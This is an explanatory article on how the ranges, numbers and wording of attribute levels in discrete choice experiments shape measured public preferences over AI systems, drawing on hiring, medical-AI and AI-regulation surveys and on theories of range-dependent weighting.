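# How attribute ranges, labels and numbers of levels shape stated public preferences over AI systems

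## How choice experiments measure preferences over AI systems

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that have the same features but differ in the values of those features. Each feature is called an attribute, and each value is called a level. For an AI system, the error rate might be an attribute and 10% one of its levels. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each level adds to an option's appeal. Marketing researchers have used such methods since the early 1970s under the name conjoint analysis, and health economists adopted them in the early 1990s. Political scientists, who usually call them conjoint experiments, adopted them later.

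Choice experiments suit AI because many of the features under debate have no price. Nobody buys a right to appeal against an automated rejection, for example, so researchers cannot infer its value from sales records. Lancsar and Louviere (2008), in *Conducting Discrete Choice Experiments to Inform Healthcare Decision Making*, make the same case for medicine, where insurance hides prices and new treatments have no sales history. Researchers can instead ask people to make hypothetical choices, but they must decide whether an AI system's error rate ranges from 10% to 30% or from 1% to 5%, how many levels to include within that range, and whether to describe errors or accuracy. The main tests of how far these decisions shape published results come from health economics and marketing rather than from research on AI.

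### From one choice to a published result

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather face. One of the tasks, in condensed form, looked like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | A human, after AI suggestions |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
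| Explanation of the decision | None | Meaningful |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | Yes | Yes |
| Human re-review after rejection | Yes | Yes |
| Independent bias audit | No | No |

A respondent chooses between two systems. System A makes a third as many wrongful rejections as System B, but System B offers a human decision and an explanation. A respondent who wants all three has to give something up, and their choice shows whether they prefer fewer wrongful rejections or the combination of a human decision and an explanation.

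That click produces two rows of data, with a 1 for the chosen system and a 0 for the other. Each respondent completed eight tasks, which gave 30,704 rows. Because a computer drew the levels at random, systems with a human decision-maker were on average no more accurate, and no better explained, than systems without one. A difference in how often people chose them therefore reflects the human role. Respondents chose 60.4% of the systems in which a human decided after AI suggestions and 32.0% of those in which the AI decided alone. They chose 64.2% of the systems with a 10% error rate and 35.7% of those with a 30% rate. Wang and colleagues therefore report, as their main finding, that putting a human into the decision changes choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30%, the highest error rate in the survey, to 10%, the lowest.

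### Random utility and the logit formula

Percentages like these need no theory of how people choose. Most economists start from one all the same, because it lets them predict choices between particular options and work out what people would trade for what. Random utility theory splits the utility, or appeal, of an option into a part that its attributes explain and a part that looks random to the researcher:

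$$U_A = V_A + \varepsilon_A$$

Here $V_A$ is the sum of the option's part-worths. The part-worth $w_{k\ell}$ is the contribution of level $\ell$ of attribute $k$ to the option's utility. Lancsar and Louviere explain that economists think the random part $\varepsilon_A$ comes from measurement error and from attributes and tastes that the researcher did not observe. Psychologists think it comes from variability inherent in people, who may answer the same question differently on another day.

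A respondent picks A over B when $V_A - V_B$ exceeds $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$. If the random parts are independent and follow a bell-like, slightly lopsided curve known as the type I extreme value distribution, the probability of that event takes a simple form, the logit formula:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu (V_A - V_B)}}$$

When the utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. As A's utility advantage grows, the probability rises towards one, steeply at first and then more slowly. A task force report, *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016), describes conditional logit, the model built on this formula, as one of the most common ways to analyse such data.

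The scale $\mu$ measures how consistent choices are, and it is larger when the random part varies less. It cannot be estimated from a single data set, because doubling $\mu$ changes the probabilities in the same way as doubling every part-worth. Software therefore sets $\mu$ to one, so each coefficient it reports as a part-worth is actually the part-worth multiplied by the scale. Two groups with identical tastes will have different coefficients if one answers more carelessly.

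### One invented data set, several kinds of claim

Suppose an insurer uses AI to handle claims, and a survey varies three attributes: the share of valid claims the system rejects, whether customers can ask for a human review, and a monthly surcharge. All respondents have the same tastes and differ only in the random part of their utility. Each level of an attribute is equally likely to appear. The part-worths in the table are invented. The worst level of each attribute is set to zero, and the scale is set to one. The last two columns are calculated from the part-worths by averaging the logit probability over all 324 pairings of the 18 possible systems.

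| Attribute | Level | Part-worth | Marginal mean | AMCE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly rejected | 30% | 0 | 31.7% | reference |
| | 20% | 1 | 50.0% | +18.3 |
| | 10% | 2 | 68.3% | +36.7 |
| Human review on request | No | 0 | 41.0% | reference |
| | Yes | 1 | 59.0% | +17.9 |
| Monthly surcharge | 20 dollars | 0 | 41.1% | reference |
| | 10 dollars | 0.5 | 50.0% | +8.9 |
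| | None | 1 | 58.9% | +17.8 |

(Rounding accounts for gaps of a tenth of a point.)

The part-worths predict how often respondents will choose one system over another. For example, when both cost 10 dollars, a system with 10% errors and no human review has a utility of 2.5, and one with 30% errors and a review has a utility of 1.5. With this difference of one, respondents would choose the more accurate system 73% of the time. If their choices were noisier and the scale fell by half, they would choose it only 62% of the time.

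A marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents choose, whatever else those profiles contain. (A profile is one complete description of an option.) With $Y$ equal to 1 for a chosen profile and 0 for a rejected one, and $X_k$ standing for the level that attribute $k$ takes:

$$\text{MM}_{\ell} = E[\,Y \mid X_k = \ell\,]$$

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the probability of choice when one level replaces a reference level. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced it, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) counts it among the quantities that such studies most commonly aim to estimate. In symbols, with $\bar{Y}$ for the average probability of choice and $a_{-k}$ for all the attributes other than $k$:

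$$\text{AMCE}_{\ell,\ell_0} = E\big[\,\bar{Y}(\ell, a_{-k}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, a_{-k})\,\big]$$

When the researcher draws every attribute independently, as here, the AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. For human review, it is 59.0% minus 41.0%, or 17.9 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded means.

The AMCE is attractive because it assumes nothing about how people decide. However, its size depends on the other attributes in the survey, because it averages over their levels in proportions that the researcher chose. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that a poor choice of proportions could exaggerate an effect, deliberately or by accident. If every system in the invented survey had the same error rate, the AMCE of human review would be 21.7 percentage points rather than 17.9, without any change in the part-worths. The AMCE also does not show whether a majority likes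 a feature. If a feature makes 60% of respondents five points more likely to choose a system and the other 40% twenty points less likely, its AMCE is minus five points, although most respondents like it.

AMCEs can also mislead when used to compare groups of respondents, because they measure differences from a reference level and the groups may already disagree about that level. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, showed that changing the reference level can change the size and even the sign of an apparent gap between groups, and they recommend comparing marginal means instead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyses 14,239 people's choices between proposals for regulating AI, follows this recommendation and reports the AMCEs in a supplement.

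A trade-off rate expresses one attribute in units of another. If $b_k$ is the change in utility per unit of attribute $k$, the rate between attributes $k$ and $m$ is

$$T_{km} = \frac{b_k}{-\,b_m}$$

where the minus sign is there because $m$ is something people dislike, such as errors or cost. Human review adds 1 to utility and each percentage point of wrongful rejections subtracts 0.1, so respondents would accept ten more wrongful rejections per hundred valid claims in exchange for a review. Each dollar subtracts 0.05, so they would pay 20 dollars a month for it. When the unit is money the rate goes by the name of willingness to pay, and *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) computes it in just this way, from the marginal utility of each attribute and that of money.

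AMCEs do not give this rate directly, and Wang and colleagues say that differences between their effects are not rates of substitution. Some researchers do convert AMCEs into rates. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend* (2026), an audit in which language models rather than people picked the hotels, divides each AMCE by the AMCE of one dollar of price, provided that the price effects fall steadily from one level to the next. The paper also gives freedom from scale as a reason to prefer AMCEs to logit coefficients. This is right in the sense that nobody has to fix an arbitrary unit, but noise still shrinks AMCEs. If noise halves the scale in the invented survey, the AMCE of human review drops from 17.9 to 11.2 points. The trade-off rate stays at ten percentage points because the scale multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

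Relative importance is the measure that most resembles a ranking of what people care about. It divides an attribute's best-to-worst difference in part-worths by the sum of those differences over all attributes:

$$RI_k = \frac{\max_\ell w_{k\ell} - \min_\ell w_{k\ell}}{\sum_j \left(\max_\ell w_{j\ell} - \min_\ell w_{j\ell}\right)}$$

The three differences in the table are 2, 1 and 1, so the error rate has an importance of 50% and the other two attributes 25% each. The scale cancels here as well. The Choice Modelling Academy's teaching slides *Day 3 Session 3 A Attribute importance* (2025) warn against ranking attributes by statistical significance, using t-ratios (coefficients divided by their standard errors), because t-ratios reflect the precision of the estimates and grow with the number of choices in the data.

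From the same answers, the insurer could truthfully report that customers pick systems with a human review 59% of the time, that a review raises a system's chance of being picked by 18 percentage points, that a review is worth 20 dollars a month to customers, or that accuracy matters twice as much as review. Changing the survey would not affect all four results in the same way.

### What the researcher has to fix before anyone answers

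Researchers have to choose the attributes, ranges, numbers of levels and wording before the survey begins, usually with help from earlier studies, interviews and a pilot. Some of these choices limit what the data can show. Bliemer and Rose, in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, note that two levels of a numerical attribute are enough to estimate a straight line, while a curve requires at least three. They add that a wide range, such as 10 to 50 dollars, generally yields smaller standard errors than a narrow one, such as 25 to 30 dollars, as long as the levels remain realistic. Researchers therefore have a sound statistical reason to widen a range, regardless of how much the public cares about the attribute.

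The consequences for the result fall under three heads, which are easy to run together.

Part of the effect is arithmetic, because relative importance depends on the best and worst levels shown. If the invented survey had offered only error rates of 10% and 20%, the importance of accuracy would have dropped from a half to a third without any change in respondents' preferences. The trade-off rate would have stayed the same because it is measured per percentage point.

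The range may also change how much weight people give the attribute. A difference of ten percentage points can seem large in a survey where error rates differ by at most ten points, and small in one where they differ by up to fifty. Lancsar and Louviere advise using a sufficiently wide range because respondents may ignore an attribute whose levels hardly differ. If the weight changes, so does the utility of each percentage point, and with it every trade-off rate that involves errors. Hainmueller and colleagues mention effects of the range and number of levels in a footnote, as a concern about analysts who assume that a numerical attribute has a linear effect. Estimating each level separately removes that assumption, but respondents still see the same levels, so the range and number of levels may still affect their answers.

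Finally, the levels and their wording can change what people think they are choosing between. Bliemer and Rose point out that "medium" quality means different things to different people, and they prefer to describe a concrete characteristic. Respondents also fill in what a description leaves out. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that applicants took the offer of an appeal as a sign that a system performed better than its stated error rate. If so, those applicants' choices reflect the value they place on both the appeal and a more accurate system than the one described.

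In real data, a difference between coefficients can have more than one explanation. Suppose two groups of respondents see different ranges of error rates, and the coefficient on errors is smaller in one group. People in that group may care less about each percentage point, they may not believe the figures, or they may be answering less consistently, which would shrink all their coefficients together. Comparing ratios of coefficients removes the effect of inconsistency, because the shared scale factor cancels out. The ratios don't show whether people cared less or disbelieved the figures, so the researcher would have to ask respondents what they took the figures to mean.

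## Published choice experiments on AI and the levels they used

A systematic review published in August 2026 covers 27 studies of medical AI with 28 choice experiments, all from 2021 or later. Patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between AI tools for tasks such as screening, diagnosis and treatment. The reviewers' main finding is that people care most about whether the AI works. In 17 of 30 application contexts (each being one use of AI for one kind of condition), the most important attribute concerned effectiveness, a category that includes diagnostic accuracy. In 14 contexts, the least important attribute concerned usability, such as how the tool presents its results or how fast it responds. Of the 163 attributes in these experiments, 60 concerned usability and 45 concerned performance. The reviewers conclude that researchers often ask about features that matter little to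 respondents.

The reviewers ranked the attributes by relative importance, which they calculated themselves where a study did not report it. Relative importance depends on the levels shown, so they warn that the design of some studies may have affected the ranking. Their example is a Chinese experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% and diagnosis took 0, 15 or 30 minutes. They suspect that the narrow range of times made speed look less important than it was.

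Liu and colleagues estimated that in 2020 their respondents would have paid about 26 US cents for one more percentage point of accuracy and about one cent for a diagnosis one minute faster. Over the whole range of levels, accuracy was therefore worth about 10 dollars and time about 30 cents. At those prices, diagnosis times would have had to differ by roughly 17 hours to matter as much as accuracy, although the one-cent figure is so heavily rounded that the answer could lie anywhere between about 12 and 35 hours. A range of an hour or two would not have changed which attribute mattered more, but a range of several days, a plausible wait for a diagnosis, might well have, provided that the price of a minute stayed the same.

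The number of attributes in each category also affects the reviewers' count. Effectiveness attributes made up 28 of the 163, so by chance one would come first in about five of the 30 contexts. One came first in 17, although four of those come from a single Australian study that ran four scenarios. There were so many usability attributes that by chance one would come last in about 11 contexts, and one came last in 14. The evidence that people put effectiveness first is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they put usability last. However, a usability attribute came first in four of the seven contexts where AI supports a decision.

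### Job applicants and wrongful rejections

Average marginal component effects depend on the levels too, as the AI hiring experiment shows. Wang and colleagues recruited their 1,919 job seekers through Prolific, an online panel, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They estimated these effects on the probability that an applicant chose a hiring system:

| Change in the hiring system | AMCE (percentage points) |
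|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, instead of the AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The figure for a human decision combines two levels. Applicants slightly preferred a human who decides after receiving AI suggestions (28.7 points) to one who sees only the applicants the AI let through (25.7 points).

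The top two effects in the table are statistically indistinguishable (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.7 to 3.3 points), but only when the accuracy effect is measured as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Each additional percentage point of wrongful rejections lowered the probability of choice by an almost constant 1.4 points, so if the study had used only error rates of 10% and 20%, the human role would have looked about twice as valuable as accuracy.

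The other four features were either present or absent. An appeal could mean a glance at the file or a thorough second review, and the survey did not include any delay or effort for the applicant. Respondents had to imagine the quality of each feature, so rankings such as appeal above explanation apply to the versions they imagined.

The experiment was mainly designed to find out why applicants value these features. If they want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, it should matter more to them when the system makes more mistakes. But the effect of an appeal changed by only 0.1 percentage points between a 10% and a 30% error rate (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.2). Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any change of less than five points as negligible. The opt-out and the bias audit passed the same test, but human involvement did not. Its effect was 28.5 points at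 an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. This decline is also the opposite of what we would expect if applicants valued human involvement only for correcting mistakes, but it is not significant in a logit model, and Wang and colleagues do not rely on it.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction account, but only for the range of error rates tested. The survey included no system that was nearly free of error, and a system that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten still leaves many errors for appeals to correct. Applicants might value an appeal much less if the error rate were 1%. Wang and colleagues also point out that applicants may lose faith in appeals as errors increase, which could offset the greater need for them.

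Careless answering probably does not explain the main effects. When Wang and colleagues dropped everyone who failed any of three quality checks, no effect changed by more than half a percentage point. Respondents also rated how acceptable each system was, and the attributes ranked in a similar order on those ratings.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

The regulation experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* has no numerical levels. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop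 it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a difference of 12 percentage points. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, which pulls both averages towards 50%. When the purposes differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large as the preference for safety.

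The direction of the safety result is fairly secure. The effect appeared in all three areas of use and was slightly stronger among the 61% of respondents who passed a demanding attention check. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072) in the main, weighted analysis.

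The smaller preferences are less stable. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The preference for government over firms was also 4.0 points stronger on the second topic respondents saw than on the first, and 2.9 points stronger on the third. Since the overall preference is only about three points, the preference on the first topic is unlikely to have exceeded one point.

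Lundgren and Tallberg had respondents read about both the benefits and the risks of AI in each area before making their choices, partly so that "innovation" would not seem more abstract than "safety". But the levels did not specify amounts. Respondents were not told how many harms the safety proposal would prevent, or whether it would reduce innovation and by how much. The 12 points therefore show which purpose people favour when they know nothing else about its consequences, but not how much innovation they would give up for a given gain in safety. They also do not show that the purpose of regulation matters four times as much as who writes it, because a starker contrast on either attribute could have changed that ratio.

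### Accuracy against explanation

Two studies from 2021 found almost opposite public preferences between accurate medical AI and AI that can explain its decisions. Their respondents had not yet encountered chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the percentages are out of date. The disagreement is still useful because the two research teams chose very different levels.

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues surveyed 1,027 Danish adults for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. In each of 12 tasks, respondents chose one of three AI systems for hospitals or rejected them all. The most important attribute was whether a physician or the system was responsible for the final decision, with a relative importance of 46.8%, followed by explanation (27.3%), testing for discrimination (14.8%) and performance (6.6%).

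van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Thirty-six people heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days in February 2019. They then voted on three fixed systems in four scenarios. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its reasoning fully. System B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and system C beat the expert and explained nothing. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose system C, and for matching donated kidneys to patients 33 did. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where people need to know only that they have won. The votes looked different outside medicine. In recruitment 20 jurors chose system B, and in criminal justice system A came first with 15 votes.

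In most later studies, people favoured accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants thought it important that an AI's decisions be understandable, but gave this up when it reduced accuracy. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between medical visits in which an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. The attributes included the AI's performance and a clinician's presence, but not explanation. Performance had the largest effect, 32.5 percentage points from worst level to best, compared with 18.4 for a clinician's presence.

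| Study | Accuracy or performance | Explanation or human role | Which mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ploug and colleagues | Equal to, somewhat better or significantly better than a physician | As explainable as a physician's decision, less explainable, or no explanation; physician or system responsible | Responsibility, then explanation |
| van der Veer and colleagues | Below, at or beyond the level of a human expert | Full, partial or no explanation, always less as accuracy rises | Accuracy in medicine; a balance or explanation elsewhere |
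| Nussberger and colleagues | Accuracy in direct conflict with interpretability | Whether people can understand how the AI decides | Accuracy |
| Bracic and colleagues | Worse than a general practitioner, equal to one, equal to a specialist, or better than a specialist | Clinician present or absent; no explanation attribute | Performance |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrongly rejects 30%, 20% or 10% of qualified applicants | No explanation or a meaningful one; AI alone or a human decides | Accuracy over explanation; level with a human role |

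The Danish survey stands out because its worst AI performed as well as a physician, while its levels for explanation went down to none and responsibility could pass entirely to the system. Ploug and colleagues say that the low weight of performance "arguably reflects" these levels. They left out worse systems because they expected hospitals to adopt only AI that performs at least as well as their staff. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the result conditional on AI performing at least that well. The paper states this condition in its final section but not in the abstract's conclusion, which lists the three factors most important to the public.

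The American data show how much the choice of lowest level can matter. Of the 32.5 points that Bracic and colleagues found for performance, 19.1 came from the step between an AI that is worse than a general practitioner and one that is equally good. Going from there to an AI that is better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for a clinician's presence. If the American survey had started at the same level as the Danish one, the human role would probably have had a larger effect than performance there too. This comparison is approximate, because removing the worst level would also have changed the alternatives that each visit competed against. When respondents explained their first choice, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% the clinician, which also suggests that the two were close in importance.

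The same reasoning applies to Denmark, though only crudely. The part-worths for performance spanned 0.59, against 1.94 for explanation and 3.80 for responsibility. If a level below the physician's had widened the Danish span by the same proportion as it did the American one, performance would have spanned about 1.4. That is more than testing for discrimination, at 1.20, but still less than explanation and far less than responsibility.

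The part-worths also show roughly how the Danish respondents would have made the jurors' choice. In the medical scenarios, nearly all jurors preferred system C to system B, giving up a partial explanation to go from expert to better-than-expert accuracy. The closest Danish equivalents are an AI that is significantly better than a physician but gives no explanation, and one that is as good as a physician but less explainable. Their part-worths add up to −0.57 and −0.59 respectively, so the average Danish respondent would have been almost indifferent between them. Both systems are at least as good as a physician, so this comparison does not depend on the missing level. Different ranges therefore account for only part of the disagreement.

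The rest could come from what the words conveyed. Respondents had to guess how much better "significantly better than a physician" meant. Ploug and colleagues considered percentages but decided against them because people might misunderstand them and because they could suggest a false precision. The jurors, by contrast, had days to discuss what greater accuracy would do for a stroke patient. van der Veer and colleagues add that the accuracy levels were meant to offer clear choices and did not necessarily reflect how well real systems perform. Explanation always fell as accuracy rose, so no juror could vote for a system that was best on both, and the votes show preferences only for the particular trade-offs offered. More jurors might have kept the partial explanation if the gap in accuracy between systems B and C had been smaller.

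Levels cannot easily explain why the same jurors voted differently in different scenarios, because systems A, B and C compared with human experts in the same way in every scenario. The jurors' reasons suggest that their votes depended on what the AI was used for. They thought a rejected job applicant or an offender could learn something from an explanation, and they worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in stroke care. The choice of witnesses may also have contributed. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from people close to patients, including someone waiting for a kidney, while in the other scenarios they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts who would use the systems.

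High stakes do not fully account for the pattern either. Nussberger and colleagues found that people put accuracy ahead of interpretability especially when stakes were high and resources scarce. That fits the kidney vote but fits the criminal justice vote poorly, since judging whether someone will reoffend is also a high-stakes decision.

The form of the question also matters, because a survey that asks only about explanation does not measure what people would give up for it. In representative American and British samples, Nussberger and colleagues' participants rated the importance of understandable AI at an average of 3.7 on a five-point scale, across a wide variety of uses. The instructions asked them to rate its importance even if the AI performed accurately, so they did not have to trade accuracy for it. Thirteen of the 36 jurors called it at least fairly important that an individual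 receive an explanation of a kidney-matching decision, yet only three voted for a system that offered one. Someone can sincerely want an explanation and still give it up for a better chance of a successful transplant.

Effects are also hard to compare when some attributes vary between something and nothing while others vary between two versions of the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 American patients to choose between information labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. High rather than low performance raised acceptance, as did information about regulatory approval, oversight by a health care provider and the app's added value over usual care. These four effects ranged from 13.3% to 17.9%. For all of them except performance, the study compared a label that included the information with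 one that omitted it. Data privacy and the management of device safety mattered less, but for these the study compared opt-in with opt-out data sharing, and proactive with reactive auditing. Patients who saw either version knew that the developer had some arrangement in place, so their answers show only that the choice between those arrangements mattered little to them. They may still care a great deal about having no privacy protection at all.

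Researchers would have to assign respondents at random to surveys that differ only in their levels to find out how much of the disagreement over accuracy comes from those levels. For example, the options could include an AI that performs worse than a physician for half of a Danish sample but not for the other half. None of the studies compared here did this, so the effect of their levels can't be separated from the effects of country, year, scenario and wording.

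## What theory predicts when the levels change

Even if job seekers' preferences never change, the ranking of features in the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues depends on the error rates in the survey. If each percentage point of wrongful rejections lowers the probability of choice by about 1.4 points whatever the range, simple multiplication gives the effect that a survey with a narrower range would have found:

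| Error rates in the survey | Effect of the lowest rather than the highest rate (percentage points) | Rank of accuracy among the six features |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 28.5 | First, level with a human decision (27.2) |
| 10% to 20% | 14.3 | Third, just below an appeal (15.6) |
| 10% to 15% | 7.1 | Fifth, level with a bias audit (6.8) |

Accuracy falls from first place to fifth even though nobody's preferences have changed. The figures are approximate because, with smaller differences in errors, more choices would depend on the other features, and the effects of those features would grow a little. The multiplication also fails for very wide ranges. Error rates from 0% to 80% would imply an effect of 114 points, but a probability can't change by more than 100 points.

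This arithmetic assumes that the range does not affect how much each percentage point matters to people. Several theories in psychology and economics imply that it does, but they differ on the direction of the effect.

### Why the range might change the weight

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, in which people judge the size of something by comparing it with the other values they have in view. The judgement $J$ of a value $x$ is a compromise between its position in the range and its rank:

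$$J(x) = a\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} + (1-a)\,\frac{\text{rank}(x) - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of different values, the lowest value has rank 1, and $a$ is the share of the judgement that depends on the range. In a survey with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the middle rate is halfway along the range and halfway up the ranking. If the researcher adds a rate of 25%, the 20% rate is still halfway along the range but only a third of the way up the ranking. If range and rank count equally ($a = 0.5$), its judged size drops from 0.50 to about 0.42, so a 20% error rate should bother people less than before, even though the range hasn't changed.

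Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, built the range part of this idea into a model of choice. People choose the option with the highest weighted utility:

$$V(c) = \sum_k w(\Delta_k)\, u_k(c_k)$$

In this formula, $u_k(c_k)$ is the utility that option $c$ provides on attribute $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the highest and lowest utility on that attribute among the options under comparison. The weight $w$ falls as the range grows, so paying the same extra amount for a convenient flight should feel worse when fares run from 400 to 450 dollars than when they run from 200 to 800. But the model also requires $w(\Delta)\cdot\Delta$ to rise with the range, so the full difference between the highest and lowest utility still counts for more when the range is wide.

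Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, use the same formula but make the opposite assumption, that an attribute's weight rises with its range, because people concentrate on the attributes in which their options differ most. When people compare life in California and the Midwest, for example, they think about the climate and neglect the many things that are similar in both places.

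The two models also make different predictions when advantages are spread over several attributes. Suppose an applicant values an appeal and an explanation together as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. This is plausible, since the average effects of the two safeguards, 15.6 and 12.8 points, add up to 28.4. The applicant must choose between a system with 10% errors and neither safeguard and a system with 30% errors and both. Focusing predicts that the applicant will choose the more accurate system, because its single large advantage draws attention. Relative thinking predicts that the applicant will choose the system with both safeguards, because each of the smaller advantages loses less weight.

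A cruder possibility is that respondents recode the levels, treating 10%, 20% and 30% as "low", "medium" and "high" and ignoring the actual sizes. Health economists have looked for this in their surveys. If respondents do recode, going from the highest level to the lowest has the same effect for any range. Relative thinking has the same consequence in its limiting case, where $w(\Delta)\cdot\Delta$ is constant and only the share of the range matters.

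Unevenly spaced levels could help distinguish recoding from relative thinking. If the error rates were 10%, 12% and 30%, respondents who recode would treat 12% as the halfway point, while relative thinkers would still see it as close to 10%. The error rates in the hiring experiment were evenly spaced, and each step changed choices by nearly the same amount. We would expect this whether applicants used the numbers or recoded them.

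### Predictions for a narrower hiring survey

One formula can represent all of these possibilities. Somerville's *Supplement to "Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice"* (2022) describes how an experiment on consumer choice generated its prices from weights that amount to

$$w(\Delta) = \Delta^{\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, the range does not affect the weight. Negative values produce relative thinking, with full recoding at −1, and positive values produce focusing. The table applies the formula to a hiring survey with error rates from 10% to 20%, half the original range. It assumes that utility falls linearly with the error rate and that the weight of a human decision stays the same. The values −0.5 and 0.5 are only illustrations.

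| Theory | $\gamma$ | Effect of 10% rather than 20% errors (percentage points) | Value of a human decision, in percentage points of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing | 0.5 | 10.1 | 27 |
| Constant weights | 0 | 14.3 | 19 |
| Relative thinking | −0.5 | 20.2 | 13.5 |
| Full recoding | −1 | 28.5 | 9.5 |

The last column shows the effect of a human decision divided by the effect of one percentage point of errors. This is only a rough exchange rate, since average effects are not true rates of substitution, but the differences are large. With constant weights, applicants would accept about 19 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants to have a human decide. With full recoding, they would accept about half as many. If the survey used error rates from 10% to 50%, the figure under full recoding would rise to about 38, so widening the range of errors would by itself quadruple the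 apparent value of a human decision.

No single measure is comparable across surveys under every theory. With constant weights, trade-off rates are comparable, but relative importance depends on the range. With full recoding, accuracy has the same relative importance in every survey, but the trade-off rate changes in proportion to the range. With focusing, or relative thinking with only partial recoding, both measures change. Reporting trade-off rates therefore removes the effect of range only if the weights are constant.

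### Which options set the range

These calculations use the range across the whole survey. In the models of focusing and relative thinking, however, the range usually comes from the options a person is choosing between, and applicants in the hiring experiment saw only two systems at a time. A pair of systems with error rates of 10% and 20% has the same range whether or not a rate of 30% appears in another task.

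Somerville proves that with two options and two attributes, weights of this kind can't change the choice. Each option is better on one attribute, and respondents still choose the one with the larger advantage because $w(\Delta)\cdot\Delta$ rises with $\Delta$. With more attributes the weights can change the choice, but the levels in other tasks still make no difference, so the researcher's range matters only if respondents carry it from one task to the next or learn it from the instructions.

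Some evidence suggests that people do keep such a range in mind. Bushong and colleagues asked 492 Americans to imagine buying a phone. One group expected to pay between 490 and 510 dollars and spend between 5 and 55 minutes in the store. The other expected to pay between 190 and 810 dollars and spend between 15 and 45 minutes. In both cases the phone turned out to cost 500 dollars and 30 minutes had passed. In the first group, 58% said they would fill in a 15-minute questionnaire to save 5 dollars, compared with 44% in the second. Both groups faced the same choice, so the difference must come from their expectations.

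How long an expected range stays in mind is an open question, which Bushong and colleagues leave to the analyst's judgement. Choice experiments could help answer it. If respondents learn the range from earlier tasks, the range should have no effect on the first task and a growing effect on later ones, unless the instructions list all the levels in advance.

Kőszegi and Szeidl think that people quickly dismiss options that are extremely bad on every attribute, so these options do not affect what people focus on. Respondents might dismiss a hiring system with a very high error rate and no safeguards, in which case adding it to the survey would not widen the range they consider.

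### Laboratory tests of focusing and relative thinking

Experimenters can test the theories against each other by keeping two options fixed and using other options to change the range. Bushong and colleagues did this with 570 online workers, who ranked four contracts for a tedious job, counting characters in a grid. Two of the contracts were the same for everyone and paid $2.20 for 14 tasks and $2.80 for 18. The other two widened the range of tasks to between 2 and 30 for some workers, and the range of pay to between $0.50 and $4.50 for others. The average pay and the average number of tasks were the same in both versions. Of the workers who saw the wide range of tasks, 46.3% preferred the contract with more work and more pay, compared with 35.5% of those who saw the wide range of pay. Each attribute mattered less when its range was wide, as relative thinking predicts.

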